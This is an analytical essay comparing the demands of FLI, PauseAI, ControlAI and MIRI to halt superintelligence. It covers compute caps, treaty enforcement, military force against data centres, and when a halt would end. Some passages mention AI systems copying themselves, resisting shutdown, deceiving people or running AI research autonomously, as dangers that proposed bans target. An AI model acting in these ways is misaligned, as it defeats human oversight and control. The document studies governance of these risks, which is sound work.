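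To enforce the research ban, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in some organisations. They would have a manageable number of people to watch. The leading AI companies employ roughly 5,000 technical staff, although about 70,000 people attend the main conferences. Governments could also pay researchers to do something else, as an international centre set up in 1994 did for Soviet nuclear scientists. But a few people developing a new kind of AI on ordinary computers might escape notice, and Scher called verifying the ban one of the plan's weak points.

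Some researchers would rather use more capable AI to work out how to make superintelligence safe. Scher and colleagues reply that any system able to solve the problem may already be dangerous. That is a reasonable fear, but they cannot be sure that no system would be both safe and capable enough to help. If such a system is possible, the agreement would delay some of the safety research it is meant to allow time for.

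Belrose's worry that a pause could lead to tyranny also applies to all this surveillance. Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse the agreement, but think the present course is worse, because an aligned superintelligence might give between one and ten people unrivalled power. This is an odd comparison for MIRI to make, since it expects a superintelligence built soon to kill everyone rather than leave anyone in power. The comparison should carry more weight with people who think the companies might succeed in aligning it.

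### Article XII and the use of force

Under Article XII, a member could attack a data centre in another country, including a country that had not signed the agreement. The member would need credible evidence that somebody there was trying, or about to try, to build a superintelligence in breach of the rules.

Except in an emergency, the member would first have to try other measures, such as trade sanctions, freezing assets, refusing visas and appealing to the UN Security Council. If these failed, it could sabotage the project by hacking, seize the chips, or destroy them by military force.

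The article requires such an attack to be necessary and proportionate. Its only aim must be to stop superintelligence, so the attacker may not annex territory or change the government. The attacker must explain publicly what it is targeting and what would make it stop. It must also minimise harm to civilians "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements", which gives the commander considerable discretion. Other members may not retaliate against an attack that follows these rules. The Executive Council reviews each attack afterwards and can punish a country that misused the article.

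These safeguards are weakest where they matter most, because the attacking country judges its own evidence and needs no prior approval. If the attacker were the United States or China, it could presumably veto any finding against itself. The definitions also set quite a low threshold for force, since they presume that a training run costing a little over a million dollars is an attempt to build superintelligence. Bombing a data centre over one such run would hardly be proportionate, but the attacker would also judge whether it was.

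The legal basis is also doubtful. The article relies on Article 51 of the UN Charter, which recognises a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Many lawyers think a country may also strike first when an attack is imminent, but a training run is not an armed attack. The members of a treaty also cannot waive the rights of a country that has not joined it.

Scher and colleagues defend the article mainly as a deterrent. Some governments may wrongly believe that a superintelligence would serve them, and sanctions might not stop them, just as sanctions did not stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons. Other treaties leave the threat of force unspoken, but Scher and colleagues think that stating the threat makes it clearer and allows the agreement to set limits on it. MIRI's May 2026 *Summary* of the agreement adds that frightened governments might attack one another even without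 a treaty, and that inspections and a way to settle disputes would give them an alternative. Abecassis compares the agreement to the defensive military coalitions that former enemies have formed against a common threat.

This argument has some merit, because governments do attack weapons programmes they fear. The draft's precedents include the Stuxnet computer worm, which destroyed Iranian centrifuges, the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in June 2025, and the bombing of Iraq in 1998. However, none of these was an attack on a nuclear power, and the two countries most able to break the agreement, China and the United States, both have nuclear weapons. Evidence that governments consider credible can also be wrong. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 to remove weapons that turned out not to exist.

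### The treaty on the book's website

MIRI had already published a similar text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It has the same training limits and cluster size, and a nearly identical Article XII. The book mentions eight chips as a clearly safe limit, a figure Scher was still using in his August 2025 talk.

The November draft and the book's treaty differ most in who would be in charge. The book's treaty would create an International Superintelligence Agency under a council of fifteen countries, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. A majority of the council could order an inspection, so China alone could not block one on its territory. The November draft gives up this advantage for a structure that the United States and China might be more willing to accept.

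The November draft is stricter than the book's treaty about medium-sized training runs. The book's treaty would let a developer go ahead if the agency did not reply within 30 days, whereas the November draft requires written approval from both countries' inspectors. The November draft is less strict about research. The book's treaty would restrict all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning, while the November draft restricts such research only if it would materially advance progress towards superintelligence or make cheating harder to detect.

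The November draft seems to have changed little since. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) republished it in July 2026, with the same title and abstract, in the proceedings of a conference on safe and ethical AI. The abstract still stated that the political will for such an agreement did not exist.

### From information-sharing to an agreement

Scher and colleagues do not expect the two governments to sign the whole text at once. They describe a hypothetical path that begins with measures costing neither side very much:

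1. The two governments promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on infrastructure such as power grids and hospitals. Each starts tracking the chips in its own territory.
2. They set up secure channels between senior officials, tell each other about their most important AI systems once a year, and give notice before large training runs.
3. They negotiate binding limits and test ways of checking how chips are being used.
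4. They bring the full agreement into force, and other countries join.

The world would then use the time to work out how to build superintelligence safely, and eventually build it.

The early steps would be useful even if the later ones never happened, because a record of where chips are would help enforce almost any rule about AI. The United States and the Soviet Union moved towards limits on nuclear weapons in a similar way, but they could take decades over it. If MIRI is right about the danger, a slow approach could finish too late. The notes to the book's treaty reflect this worry and recommend against smaller steps that only keep open the option of a later shutdown.

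Governments lack the political will for such an agreement, but MIRI argues that a policy often looks impossible until shortly before governments adopt it. It thinks a crisis or near miss, a surge of public support, or a better understanding of the danger among politicians could quickly create that will. Because an agreement takes a long time to write, MIRI wants a text ready before that happens.

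This is a good reason to write a draft, but it doesn't make the moment more likely to come. The July attack on Hugging Face was close to a near miss, yet President Trump still opposed any international scheme to govern AI. The economic stakes are also much larger than in earlier agreements. Scher notes that the market for CFCs was worth around $10 billion when governments agreed to phase them out, while Nvidia alone had a stock-market value of $4 trillion in 2025. A company's value is not the same as a year's sales, but the difference is still enormous.

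Waiting also makes the draft less adequate. The draft lets people keep running existing models because, in August 2025, those models did not seem able to speed up AI research much. Scher and colleagues warned that once models could do a substantial part of that research, an agreement would have to control their use as well as their training, which would require much more intrusive monitoring. The AI Security Institute's November letter to Burnham suggests that models are beginning to reach that point.

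## What each demand would stop: five AI projects compared

The four organisations describe what they want to stop in such different terms that it helps to apply their demands to the same work. Take five invented projects:

1. A company trains a small general model from scratch with 3 × 10²³ FLOP.
2. A company trains a large general model from scratch with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a little more than Meta used for the largest Llama 3.1.
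3. A laboratory trains a model to design proteins, using 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.
4. A company improves a frontier model it has already released, using 3 × 10²³ FLOP of reinforcement learning.
5. A company sets AI agents to choose and run AI research, and nobody approves each stage.

In this comparison, each project starts after the demand takes effect, in a country that has adopted it. For ControlAI, the project is at a British site and starts after the home secretary has listed the precursors. FLI has two columns because the results differ between its 2025 statement and its September 2026 demands.

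| Project | FLI, 2025 | FLI, September 2026 | PauseAI | ControlAI | MIRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small general model | Allowed | Unclear: no size given for licensing | Needs approval; barred if likely to beat GPT-4 | Probably allowed, with precautions | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Large general model | Probably allowed | Needs a licence | Barred unless proved safe | Unclear: no baseline for judging its skills | Barred |
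| Protein model | Allowed | Unclear: no size given for licensing | Exempt from the cap; may need approval | Probably allowed, with precautions | Barred without an exemption |
| More training for a frontier model | Unclear: no test for steps towards superintelligence | Unclear: may not count as development | Unclear: post-training not mentioned | Depends on what the training rewards | Barred |
| Research agents | Unclear: no test for steps towards superintelligence | Barred | Unclear: no rule on research | Barred | Technical body bans or supervises it |

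The 2025 statement does not clearly stop any of the five, while MIRI's draft would stop or restrict all of them.

### The small model and the large one

MIRI's draft is the simplest to apply. The small model falls in the monitored range, so the company needs approval and must hand over copies of the model if the technical body asks. The large model is fifty times over the cap, so it would be banned.

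The large model is also five times over PauseAI's limit. The small one is well under it, but may still be in trouble. If the company trained it on as much text as Llama 3.1, it would have:

(3 × 10²³) ÷ (6 × 1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.2 × 10⁹ parameters

The small model has 3.2 billion parameters, above the 1 billion at which PauseAI suggests approval might start, so the agency would have to judge whether the model was likely to exceed GPT-4. PauseAI's computation limit is 33 times what the model uses. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, they make up for that difference in about 3.2 years. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, so by the middle of 2026 a competent developer might have expected to match it with a run this small. PauseAI presumably meant its limits on computation and ability to mark roughly the same level, but they no longer do.

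The test in ControlAI's bill is whether a training run, whatever its size, produces a material improvement in a listed skill, such as hacking. The bill defines this as a meaningful increase in "the AI system's capacity", which is hard to apply to a new model, because every new model starts as random numbers with no capacity at all. Measured from that starting point, any independent hacking ability would be an improvement. If the expert instead compared the new model with others already on the market, a small model would show no improvement. For the large model, the choice of baseline could decide whether the company had to defend itself against a charge of recklessness.

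FLI's statement probably allows both models, since companies have already trained models with more computation than either and none was superintelligent. In September Aguirre asked for licences before development and before release, but set no size below which a model would be exempt. The large model would surely need a licence, and whether it could get one depends on what regulators accept as a guarantee of safety. The cap in Aguirre's 2025 essay is twenty times the computation the large model uses.

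### The protein model

This project has the least to do with superintelligence of the five, and only MIRI's draft would bar it by default. In it, Scher and colleagues leave drug discovery research unrestricted, but their training cap applies to every kind of model. The laboratory could therefore do the research, but its model uses twice the permitted computation, so training it would require an exemption that neither government vetoed. Scher and colleagues concede that their definition of AI may be too broad, and suggest refining it to exclude obviously safe systems such as spellcheckers.

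PauseAI exempts narrow systems from its cap. But its separate approval rule covers new training runs for "AI models above a certain size", with no mention of whether they are general. A protein model with more than a billion parameters might therefore still need the agency's permission.

ControlAI's list of skills includes designing biological weapons, and a model that can design useful proteins can probably design some harmful ones. But the skill counts only if the system uses it independently. If a chemist chooses the target and picks among the model's suggestions, the chemist is directing the work, so the model isn't acting independently. A court might well decide differently if the laboratory connected the model to an agent that chose its own targets and ordered the ingredients.

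FLI's leaders clearly want this sort of work to continue. In his September statement, Aguirre praises controllable AI tools that help cure diseases, but he does not say whether their makers would need a licence.

### More training for a frontier model

MIRI's draft bars this project whatever the model learns, because its computation is three times the post-training limit. The small general model uses the same amount of computation but could go ahead with approval. This difference makes some sense because the frontier model starts with far more training behind it.

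In reinforcement learning, much of the computation goes into the model's attempts at each task, and a company might try to leave that out of the total. The draft counts any process that optimises a model's parameters, including reinforcement learning, so the attempts presumably count. A company would have a stronger objection if the post-training limit blocked work to make its model safer. The draft's exemption clause mentions runs above the cap for new models but not runs above this limit, so it is uncertain whether the technical body could make an exception.

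Whether PauseAI's demand would bar the project depends on whether further training counts as training a system. If it does, the project is barred however little computation it uses, because the resulting model would be more capable than GPT-4. FLI's September demands are similarly unclear about what counts as development. If every improvement to a product counts, a company that updates its model each month would need a new licence each month.

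ControlAI's bill is more selective, requiring precautions that prevent reinforcement learning from rewarding the listed skills. A developer could still train a model to give clearer medical advice but would commit a crime by training it to break into computers. Training it to write better software could be legal or illegal, because programming skill also helps with hacking.

### The research agents

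ControlAI's bill bans this project almost word for word. It defines automated AI research as the objective of "enabling" AI systems to do such research with material autonomy, so a company might break the law by building the software the agents would use, even before they start work.

Aguirre would also stop the project, because he wants to halt the development of recursive self-improvement. Brakel's milder request, which follows one from the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, might only limit the project. FLI has not defined recursive self-improvement, but agents that choose and run research into better AI are a very clear example, unlike agents that only improve a weather model.

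MIRI's research restrictions apply whether a person or a machine does the research. If the agents were looking for better ways to train general AI, the technical body would have to ban or supervise the work. The agents would be harder to catch than people, because the draft's interviews and employment checks are meant for human researchers. Inspectors in a data centre could tell that an old model was running, but would find it much harder to tell that it was working on a new training method.

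PauseAI has no rule against the research itself. The agents could run thousands of experiments on models with fewer than a billion parameters without needing approval. The rule against deploying models with dangerous capabilities might apply, but only if using a model inside the company counts as deployment, which PauseAI does not specify. This gap is serious because companies would automate their research in-house.

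### Banning the feared result

FLI's statement and the central definition in ControlAI's bill would both ban superintelligence itself. Katalina, a lawyer who posts on the forum LessWrong, argued against bans of this kind in *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* (2025). If a law bans whatever AI leads to human extinction, nobody can show that a system fits the definition before the extinction happens, and afterward nobody can enforce the law, so it has to apply to something that happens earlier.

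ControlAI's definition covers a system that *can* cause serious damage, so a prosecutor would not have to wait for the damage. But the prosecutor would still have to prove that the system could cause it, which is nearly as difficult when nobody could safely test the system.

Another writer, TsviBT, had asked whether vague definitions matter, since courts use them all the time. Katalina replies that a society can survive a wrong verdict in a murder trial, but perhaps not a wrong decision about a superintelligence. Companies also tend to treat fines as a business cost and go as close to the legal limit as their lawyers allow, as multinationals do with tax. The life sentences ControlAI proposes would change how executives weigh that risk, but would not make the legal limit any clearer.

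The post's remedy is to ban dangerous abilities that appear earlier, with limits as precise as the ones nuclear inspectors use (8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium). The suggested bans include an AI's ability to copy itself, acquire resources on a large scale or systematically deceive people. ControlAI attempts much the same thing with its four skills, but without the precise limits.

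The nuclear comparison is weaker than it looks, because inspectors can weigh plutonium but nobody can measure deception in a similar way. Plutonium is also an ingredient of a bomb, whereas deception is something an AI system can do. The nearest AI equivalent to plutonium is computing power, which Katalina dismisses as a blunt proxy that companies would learn to game.

A ban on superintelligence alone would not stop most of the work that leads up to it, perhaps including the research agents. How much harmless work it stops depends on who enforces it. A relaxed regulator would stop nothing until very late, while a nervous one might stop any large training run in case it produced a superintelligence.

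### Capping computation

A developer knows roughly how much computation a run will use before it starts. Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent for a cap a 1974 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, because a number leaves less to argue about than a description. A numerical cap still needs rules for counting. MIRI's draft specifies how to count operations in less precise number formats, which a company might otherwise use to make a run look smaller. PauseAI has no such rule.

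A cap misses improvements that need little extra training. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, by itself, cut the computation needed for a given ability by a factor of 7.2. After another invention that good, the small general model would be as capable as one that today takes:

7.2 × (3 × 10²³) ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That is more than twice MIRI's cap. MIRI would try to keep the company from using the invention by allowing only approved methods in monitored runs. PauseAI would have to rely on its test of expected abilities. Neither could do much about a new prompting method that made an old model far better at some dangerous task, since prompting involves no training. Scher and colleagues would have the technical body watch for such discoveries and adjust the limits.

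The protein model shows that a cap can stop harmless work. Researchers at the Institute for Law & AI call this kind of mismatch between a rule and its purpose the "governance misspecification problem", and they discuss compute thresholds as an example. Exemptions help, but they require someone to judge which projects are harmless, and the cap was supposed to avoid that judgement.

### Banning abilities and research aims

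Lists of dangerous abilities come closer to what people fear, but a developer may discover an ability only after training the model. A list can also be incomplete. ControlAI's omits self-copying and resisting shutdown, both of which FLI's Pro-Human AI Declaration would forbid developers to design into AI. The home secretary could add them with Parliament's approval.

A research aim is easier to recognise in advance than an ability, because a company usually knows what it is trying to do. But ControlAI's ban on automated AI research makes no exception for narrow systems. Suppose a hospital uses software that tries thousands of designs for a tumour-detection network and trains the best one, without a doctor approving each design first. A prosecutor could argue that the software was doing AI research with material autonomy, which carries a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. A prosecution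 seems very unlikely, but the hospital's lawyers would probably want the wording changed. MIRI's draft would allow this work as long as the training runs were small.

Capping computation does well in this comparison partly because four of the five projects have a FLOP figure. It does badly on the research agents, which might be the most dangerous of the five. ControlAI's bill, by contrast, easily settles the case of the agents but leaves a developer of ordinary models unsure whether it applies. A government that wanted to stop every route to superintelligence would probably need both kinds of rule, and MIRI combines a cap with restrictions on research.

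### People who already use AI

Some of the four campaigns' demands could affect people who use today's chatbots, though none of the campaigns is asking governments to switch those chatbots off.

FLI's 2025 statement would not affect current products. Its September demands might, because Aguirre wants countries to exclude companies that cannot meet basic safety requirements. If a country excluded OpenAI, people there could lose ChatGPT unless the government let older products stay on sale. PauseAI does not want to withdraw existing models, but some could be withdrawn if an agency applied its rule against deploying models with dangerous capabilities to products already on sale.

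Under ControlAI's bill, using a current model would not be a crime unless the model was a superintelligence. A shutdown is more likely than a prosecution for use. The home secretary could send an emergency direction to anyone who develops or operates a system with a dangerous level of a listed skill, which could include a business running an open model on its own servers. The home secretary would have to consider the effect on lawful activities and whether a milder measure would be enough. If a court convicted a developer of one of the main offences, the forfeiture order would also cover copies and derivatives of the model, so customers who relied on it would presumably have to find another.

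MIRI wants people to be able to keep using existing versions of services such as ChatGPT. Someone running a model on a home computer would notice no change, since almost no individual owns more than sixteen H100s. Larger services would run under inspection, and some might go offline for a while if inspectors could not verify what their chips were doing. People in countries that refused to join could still use models over the internet at first, but Scher and colleagues suggest that member countries could cut off this access if necessary.

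The models would also age. For one the size of the largest Llama 3.1, the post-training limit allows a single update on:

10²³ ÷ (6 × 4.05 × 10¹¹) ≈ 4.1 × 10¹⁰ tokens

That is 41 billion tokens, or about 0.25% of the text Meta originally used. It would probably be enough to keep the model up to date with the news, but not to make it much more capable.

Continued access also depends on how soon an agreement begins, because a late one would have to control how people use any model that can do much of AI research by itself. Many AI companies already check conversations for attempts to make biological weapons. Checking for forbidden AI research would be harder, because much of it looks like ordinary programming, and the checks would have to satisfy both the American and Chinese governments.

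## When each halt would end and who would decide

How long people would have to make do with ageing models depends on what would end the halt. None of the four demands has an end date, and each halt would continue unless someone decided to end it.

### FLI's scientific consensus and public buy-in

The Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement would ban developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it "will be done safely and controllably" and there is "strong public buy-in". It doesn't specify who would decide whether either condition had been met. Each government would probably decide for itself, unless a treaty gave the job to an international body.

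The answer could depend on which scientists are asked. Elmore, of PauseAI US, thinks the people who develop AI are already close to a consensus but all work for the AI industry or depend on it. Academics cannot provide much of a check, because peer review takes so long that published studies usually describe models at least a year old. The companies' technical staff might also vote differently from the much larger number of people who attend the main conferences.

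It is also unclear how broad a consensus has to be. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of researchers at top AI conferences in which 38% saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, from AI that outperforms people at every task. If that share fell to 10%, many people would call it a broad consensus on safety, even though one expert in ten would still see a substantial risk of catastrophe.

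Public buy-in is easier to measure, though the result depends on the question. Hardin reports that in FLI's 2025 poll of Americans, 64% thought superintelligence should not be developed until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and only 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. The press release gives neither the wording of the questions nor the number of people polled. It also quotes Tegmark saying that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. He seems to have counted everyone outside the 5%, which would include people with no opinion.

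The 64% want to wait, and some of them might still say no after the scientists agree, for instance because they worry about their jobs. FLI would need to ask a different question to find out whether the public supports building a superintelligence.

Recent campaign texts may cite old polling. In April 2026 PauseAI put American support for a pause at 64% to 69%, the same figures it had used in October 2024. These figures therefore cannot reflect any change in public opinion after the July attack on Hugging Face.

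A government could hold a referendum instead. In 1978 Austrians voted by 50.5% to 49.5% against opening a completed nuclear power station, and Austria has banned nuclear power ever since. FLI's condition is stricter, since a win by one percentage point would hardly show strong buy-in.

FLI has a separate condition for recursive self-improvement. In *We must pressure AI companies*, Brakel (2026) wants countries to press companies to limit it "until the research to make it safe has been done". Again, he doesn't say who would decide when that has happened. Because he asks for pressure rather than a law, this limit could also lapse without any decision if governments lost interest.

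### PauseAI's agency and the veto

PauseAI's October 2024 proposal requires a guarantee of safety for each training run above its limits, so the pause could end gradually as the agency approved more runs. The agency would also hold regular meetings on the progress of safety research. PauseAI accepts that the alignment problem may be unsolvable, in which case it would never allow such training.

PauseAI also requires strong democratic control, because it considers a superintelligence too powerful for a single company or country to control. The 2026 version gives this condition some force by letting "a sufficiently large coalition of opposing countries" veto the deployment of a superhuman system, even a safe one. The coalition could also object to the instructions or values that developers gave the system. Much depends on how large the coalition must be, since a group of only five countries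 could use the veto to demand money or influence, while a requirement of a hundred might leave the veto unable to protect anyone.

PauseAI is inconsistent about the safety test for ending a pause. On its page about how a pause might go wrong, it first asks for a broad consensus that people know how to develop frontier AI safely. Later on the page, it wants development to resume "when building provably safe AI becomes possible". Mowshowitz doubts that anyone can ever prove a superintelligence safe, and thinks people would have to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, as they do with most other things. If he is right, the pause could end only under the consensus test.

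The charter that PauseAI Global adopted in March 2026 sets a condition that is much easier to meet. It calls for a pause until binding international safety standards are in place, and says the movement is not asking for a permanent stop to AI development. Governments could write binding standards even if no one had solved alignment. The treaty that started the pause might even contain them, in which case the pause would end as soon as it began. The charter is mainly about how the movement is organised, so this is probably a loose summary and not a change of policy, but a government that wanted to end the pause early could quote it.

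### ControlAI's bill and its earlier plan

ControlAI's bill sets no condition for ending its ban on superintelligence. Its six-monthly reviews cover the precautions and emergency shutdowns, not the ban. The bill's list of what a worldwide prohibition should include has no terms for ending it either. The Sanders–Casar bill would also make its ban on superintelligence permanent.

Only Parliament could lift the British ban, by repealing or amending the Act. This would be politically difficult but legally simple. A government with a majority in the Commons could do it without any scientific finding about safety, although it would first have to deal with any treaty Britain had joined in the meantime.

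ControlAI's earlier plan, *A Narrow Path*, went further into the future. It has three phases:

- Safety: countries pass laws and set up institutions to stop anyone from developing superintelligence for the next 20 years.
- Stability: international institutions keep those controls from collapsing under rivalry between countries or secret projects.
- Flourishing: scientists work out how to build transformative AI that stays under human control.

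The 20 years are an estimate of how long the measures would hold if governments carried them out correctly, not an expiry date for the ban. The bill covers roughly the first phase in one country, and its duty to seek a treaty is a step towards the second. It contains nothing like the third, so an MP who read only the bill might reasonably conclude that ControlAI wants a permanent ban.

### MIRI's two governments

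MIRI's draft agreement would also have unlimited duration, but Scher and colleagues do discuss how it might end. They expect the halt to last potentially decades, and suggest lifting it when:

- alignment researchers have a years-long record of solving the problems they work on,
- experts have reached an established consensus that the methods for aligning a superintelligence work,
- strong controls exist against misuse and the spread of dangerous AI, and
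- a globally monitored project is ready to develop AI with due caution.

World leaders might also want to deal with unemployment or the concentration of power first. Scher and colleagues say a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially compared with the present race but might not be enough. They would rather prepare for a long halt that leaders can shorten than for a short one that proves too brief.

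These conditions are suggestions. The United States and China would decide when the halt ends, as the first two members of the Executive Council. Other members may recommend amendments, but the council does not have to adopt them. The two governments could therefore end the halt for everyone, even if every other member objected.

The council would invite all members to a conference every three years to review how the agreement was working. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has a similar conference every five years. Scher and colleagues chose a shorter interval because AI changes quickly, and think it may need to be shorter still.

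The Coalition Technical Body can revise the training limits without a formal amendment to the agreement, unless the council vetoes the change. For example, it could raise the cap from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOP if neither government objected. The halt could therefore loosen gradually, much as PauseAI's might.

MIRI's draft also lets a country withdraw on 12 months' notice if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. The Chemical Weapons Convention has almost the same wording but requires only 90 days' notice. Leaving would have much heavier consequences under MIRI's draft. During the notice period, the country would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. Afterwards, other members could still attack its data centres under Article XII if it tried to build a superintelligence.

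Members could perhaps hold a small country to these terms, but it is hard to imagine anyone making the United States dismantle its data centres. If it left, the council would also lose half its founding membership. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty and suggest that the United States and China could install mutual kill switches, so that each could permanently shut down the other's clusters. That would discourage withdrawal, but neither military is likely to welcome it.

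### What would happen after eight years?

Suppose all four halts begin on the same day. Eight years later, most alignment researchers say a method for controlling a superintelligence works. A minority disagrees, and the public is evenly split on whether to build a superintelligence.

| Demand | Test | Judge | Result after eight years |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLI, 2025 statement | Broad scientific consensus and strong public buy-in | Not named | Ban continues, for lack of public support |
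| FLI, on recursive self-improvement | Research to make it safe is done | Not named | Limit might end |
| PauseAI's proposal | Guaranteed safety and democratic control | International agency; a coalition of countries can veto deployment | Pause probably continues, but the agency might approve some runs |
| ControlAI's bill | None | Parliament | Ban continues unless Parliament repeals it |
| MIRI's draft | Suggested conditions only | United States and China, by consensus | Halt continues unless both agree to end it |

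FLI's statement would most clearly keep the ban in place, because an evenly split public is not strong buy-in, whatever the scientists think. FLI's older policy, a moratorium of at least 15 years, would also have at least seven years left. But Brakel's condition does not depend on public support, so if governments decided that the research was done, companies could resume recursive self-improvement while the ban on superintelligence was still in force.

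PauseAI's answer depends on which of its texts a government follows. The 2024 proposal would probably keep the pause in place, because a majority opinion does not guarantee safety. The condition on the page about risks is a broad consensus, which a large enough majority might satisfy. Under the charter, the disagreement among researchers would not matter if binding standards already existed. The split in public opinion would matter mainly through the 2026 veto, which countries with hostile voters could use together.

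In Britain, a researcher who used the new method to build a perfectly obedient superintelligence could still go to prison for life. MPs whose voters were evenly split would probably keep the law. But a government that wanted the economic benefits of superintelligence could repeal it even if most scientists thought the method would fail.

Under MIRI's draft, review conferences would have taken place in the third and sixth years, with another due in the ninth. The United States and China could end the halt without waiting for that conference if they both trusted the majority of researchers. Neither the dissenting scientists nor the public would have a formal say. If only one government was convinced, the halt would continue. Each government might also suspect the other of being better prepared to race and wanting to end the halt for that reason.

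Under any of the four halts, the minority would have a strong argument that the method was untested on a superintelligence, because nobody had been allowed to build one. MIRI's cap would have kept new models small throughout the eight years, so a good record might show only that the method worked on weak systems. Advocates of a halt would have to decide how much evidence from weaker models to accept.

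### Too hard to lift, or too easy?

A commenter on Mowshowitz's post asked whether any technology, from fire to mobile phones, had ever met FLI's two conditions, and thought the conditions were an excuse to hold AI back more or less forever. Ball's objection to the conditional wording surprised Kokotajlo, who had assumed the drafters added the conditions as a compromise to appeal to people like Ball.

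FLI's condition of strong public buy-in is probably unusual for a new technology. Nobody asked the public to approve the car before companies sold it. Medicines have to pass a scientific test, but regulators don't require strong public support for each new drug, and they can rely on trials in which a failure harms a limited number of people. Such a trial might not be possible for a superintelligence. FLI can fairly answer that its conditions are unusual because the possible harm is unusual, but that doesn't make them easier to meet.

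PauseAI discusses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's version of this worry, which is that fear of AI might grow during a pause until all AI development became taboo. People would then lose its benefits, including help with other threats to human survival. PauseAI replies that campaigners can prevent this by stating clearly when development should resume, and that it wants to stop only the largest general models. This answer is sensible, but it would be more convincing if PauseAI always stated the same condition for resuming.

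ControlAI's bill does not have a vague exit condition, but it provides no procedure for recognising that somebody has found a way to control a superintelligence. If somebody did, its supporters' argument that Britain would give up nothing worth having would no longer hold.

Vague conditions can also end a halt too early. Kokotajlo remembers people at OpenAI saying they needed to "sell the public on AGI" or the public would not let them build it. Companies with a lot to gain could spend heavily on persuading the public. If the scientists whose agreement counted depended on the industry, the companies could influence both of FLI's conditions.

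FLI's best protection is requiring both scientific agreement and public support, so a successful advertising campaign would not be enough by itself to end the halt. Elmore expects a pause to make the scientific judgment more trustworthy, because independent researchers would have time to study the models and could form their own consensus while private companies were not running ever larger training runs. PauseAI's veto would let countries refuse a system even after the agency was satisfied with it.

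MIRI relies on two rivals finding it hard to agree. Scher and colleagues argue that the consensus rule protects the agreement from short-term pressure to relax the limits. It would if only one government came under pressure, but companies in both countries would want to train larger models, and the two governments might give in together. Scher and colleagues also expect that leaders may one day have to weigh the danger of a secret project against the danger of ending the agreement and building a superintelligence themselves. A frightened government might choose to build one before anyone had met the safety conditions.

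Of the four, MIRI's suggested conditions would probably give a government the most to check, because a record of solving problems over several years is harder to fake than a poll result. They would be a better safeguard if the agreement required the council to apply them.

### What to do during the halt

The campaigns differ on how people should use the time during a halt. FLI wants companies to build controllable tools for particular problems in health, energy and education. It is also a partner in an initiative, with an $875,000 grant, to research how to govern and control AI systems that improve themselves, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *IST Launches Initiative for Managing the Risks from Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). The grant is small for research whose completion is supposed to end a global limit, since MIRI alone expected to spend about eight times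 as much in 2025.

MIRI wants the world to strengthen international coordination, make critical infrastructure more resilient and research how to design superhuman minds safely. Scher and colleagues doubt that AI systems could do enough of the safety research for a short pause to be sufficient. Researchers would need either to trust early human-level systems or to get honest work out of systems they didn't trust. Scher and colleagues call relying on AI for this research an irresponsible gamble, though they accept that it might work if developers were much more cautious than they are now.

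PauseAI would allow approved training runs for safety research. Elmore also lists many questions to settle, starting with whether alignment is possible at all. Doctors could run proper trials of narrow AI for cancer treatment. Governments would have to decide what to do about people who lose their jobs, which work to reserve for humans, and whether it is ethical to use AI that may be sentient. Elmore also asks how countries without AI industries would share the benefits, and notes that the Non-Proliferation Treaty offered countries without nuclear weapons help with civilian nuclear power.

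PauseAI and MIRI differ on whether countries should eventually develop advanced AI together. PauseAI fears that a single organisation would be a single point of failure, and it would postpone the question until countries had stopped racing. Scher and colleagues suggest making a globally monitored project one of the conditions for lifting the restrictions.

*A Narrow Path* prioritizes the science of measuring intelligence and engineering methods that make AI safe by design. Better measurement would help all four campaigns, because regulators cannot reliably tell how close a model is to superintelligence. ControlAI's bill focuses much more on emergencies. It would have the government rehearse its plans for a superintelligence every six months but would not fund any research into how to control one.

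## Whom each organisation tries to persuade, and with what results

A government has to start any halt, and the four organisations disagree about who can bring that about. FLI works through famous people and the general public. PauseAI recruits ordinary citizens, ControlAI approaches legislators individually, and MIRI writes for policymakers and for people who will read a book about extinction.

The four organisations have very different budgets. Fournes's *Crunch Time is Now. Drop Everything* puts FLI's total spending in 2024 at $17 million and ControlAI's budget at roughly ten times PauseAI's. FLI's total presumably includes its grants and its work on other dangers, so its campaign against superintelligence cost less. MIRI's budget for 2025 was $7.1 million, less than half of FLI's 2024 total. PauseAI's British chapter, which organises some of the movement's biggest marches, costs about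 £100,000 a year. Goldman's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026) reports that FLI is also PauseAI's largest single funder.

### FLI: famous names and unlikely allies

An open letter is an indirect way to persuade politicians. Journalists cover it because of who signed, and a politician who later takes the same position can point to the names. FLI looks for signatories who would normally avoid each other. Those who signed its Statement on Superintelligence include Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks; Steve Bannon, President Trump's former strategist; and Prince Harry.

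FLI did the same with organisations for the Pro-Human AI Declaration, whose listed backers include Progressive Democrats of America, the conservative Institute for Family Studies, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Congress of Christian Leaders. Because the list includes supporters of both American parties, neither party can easily dismiss the declaration as the other side's cause. But the names are weak evidence of support for a ban on superintelligence, because most of the declaration is about other things and a union may have backed it to protect its members' jobs.

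The statement's website has shown 71,390 signatures, while ControlAI has given a total of over 120,000. The most likely explanation is that the lower count is older, since the total kept growing after the launch. If so, 120,000 is the better figure, though signing online takes less than a minute.

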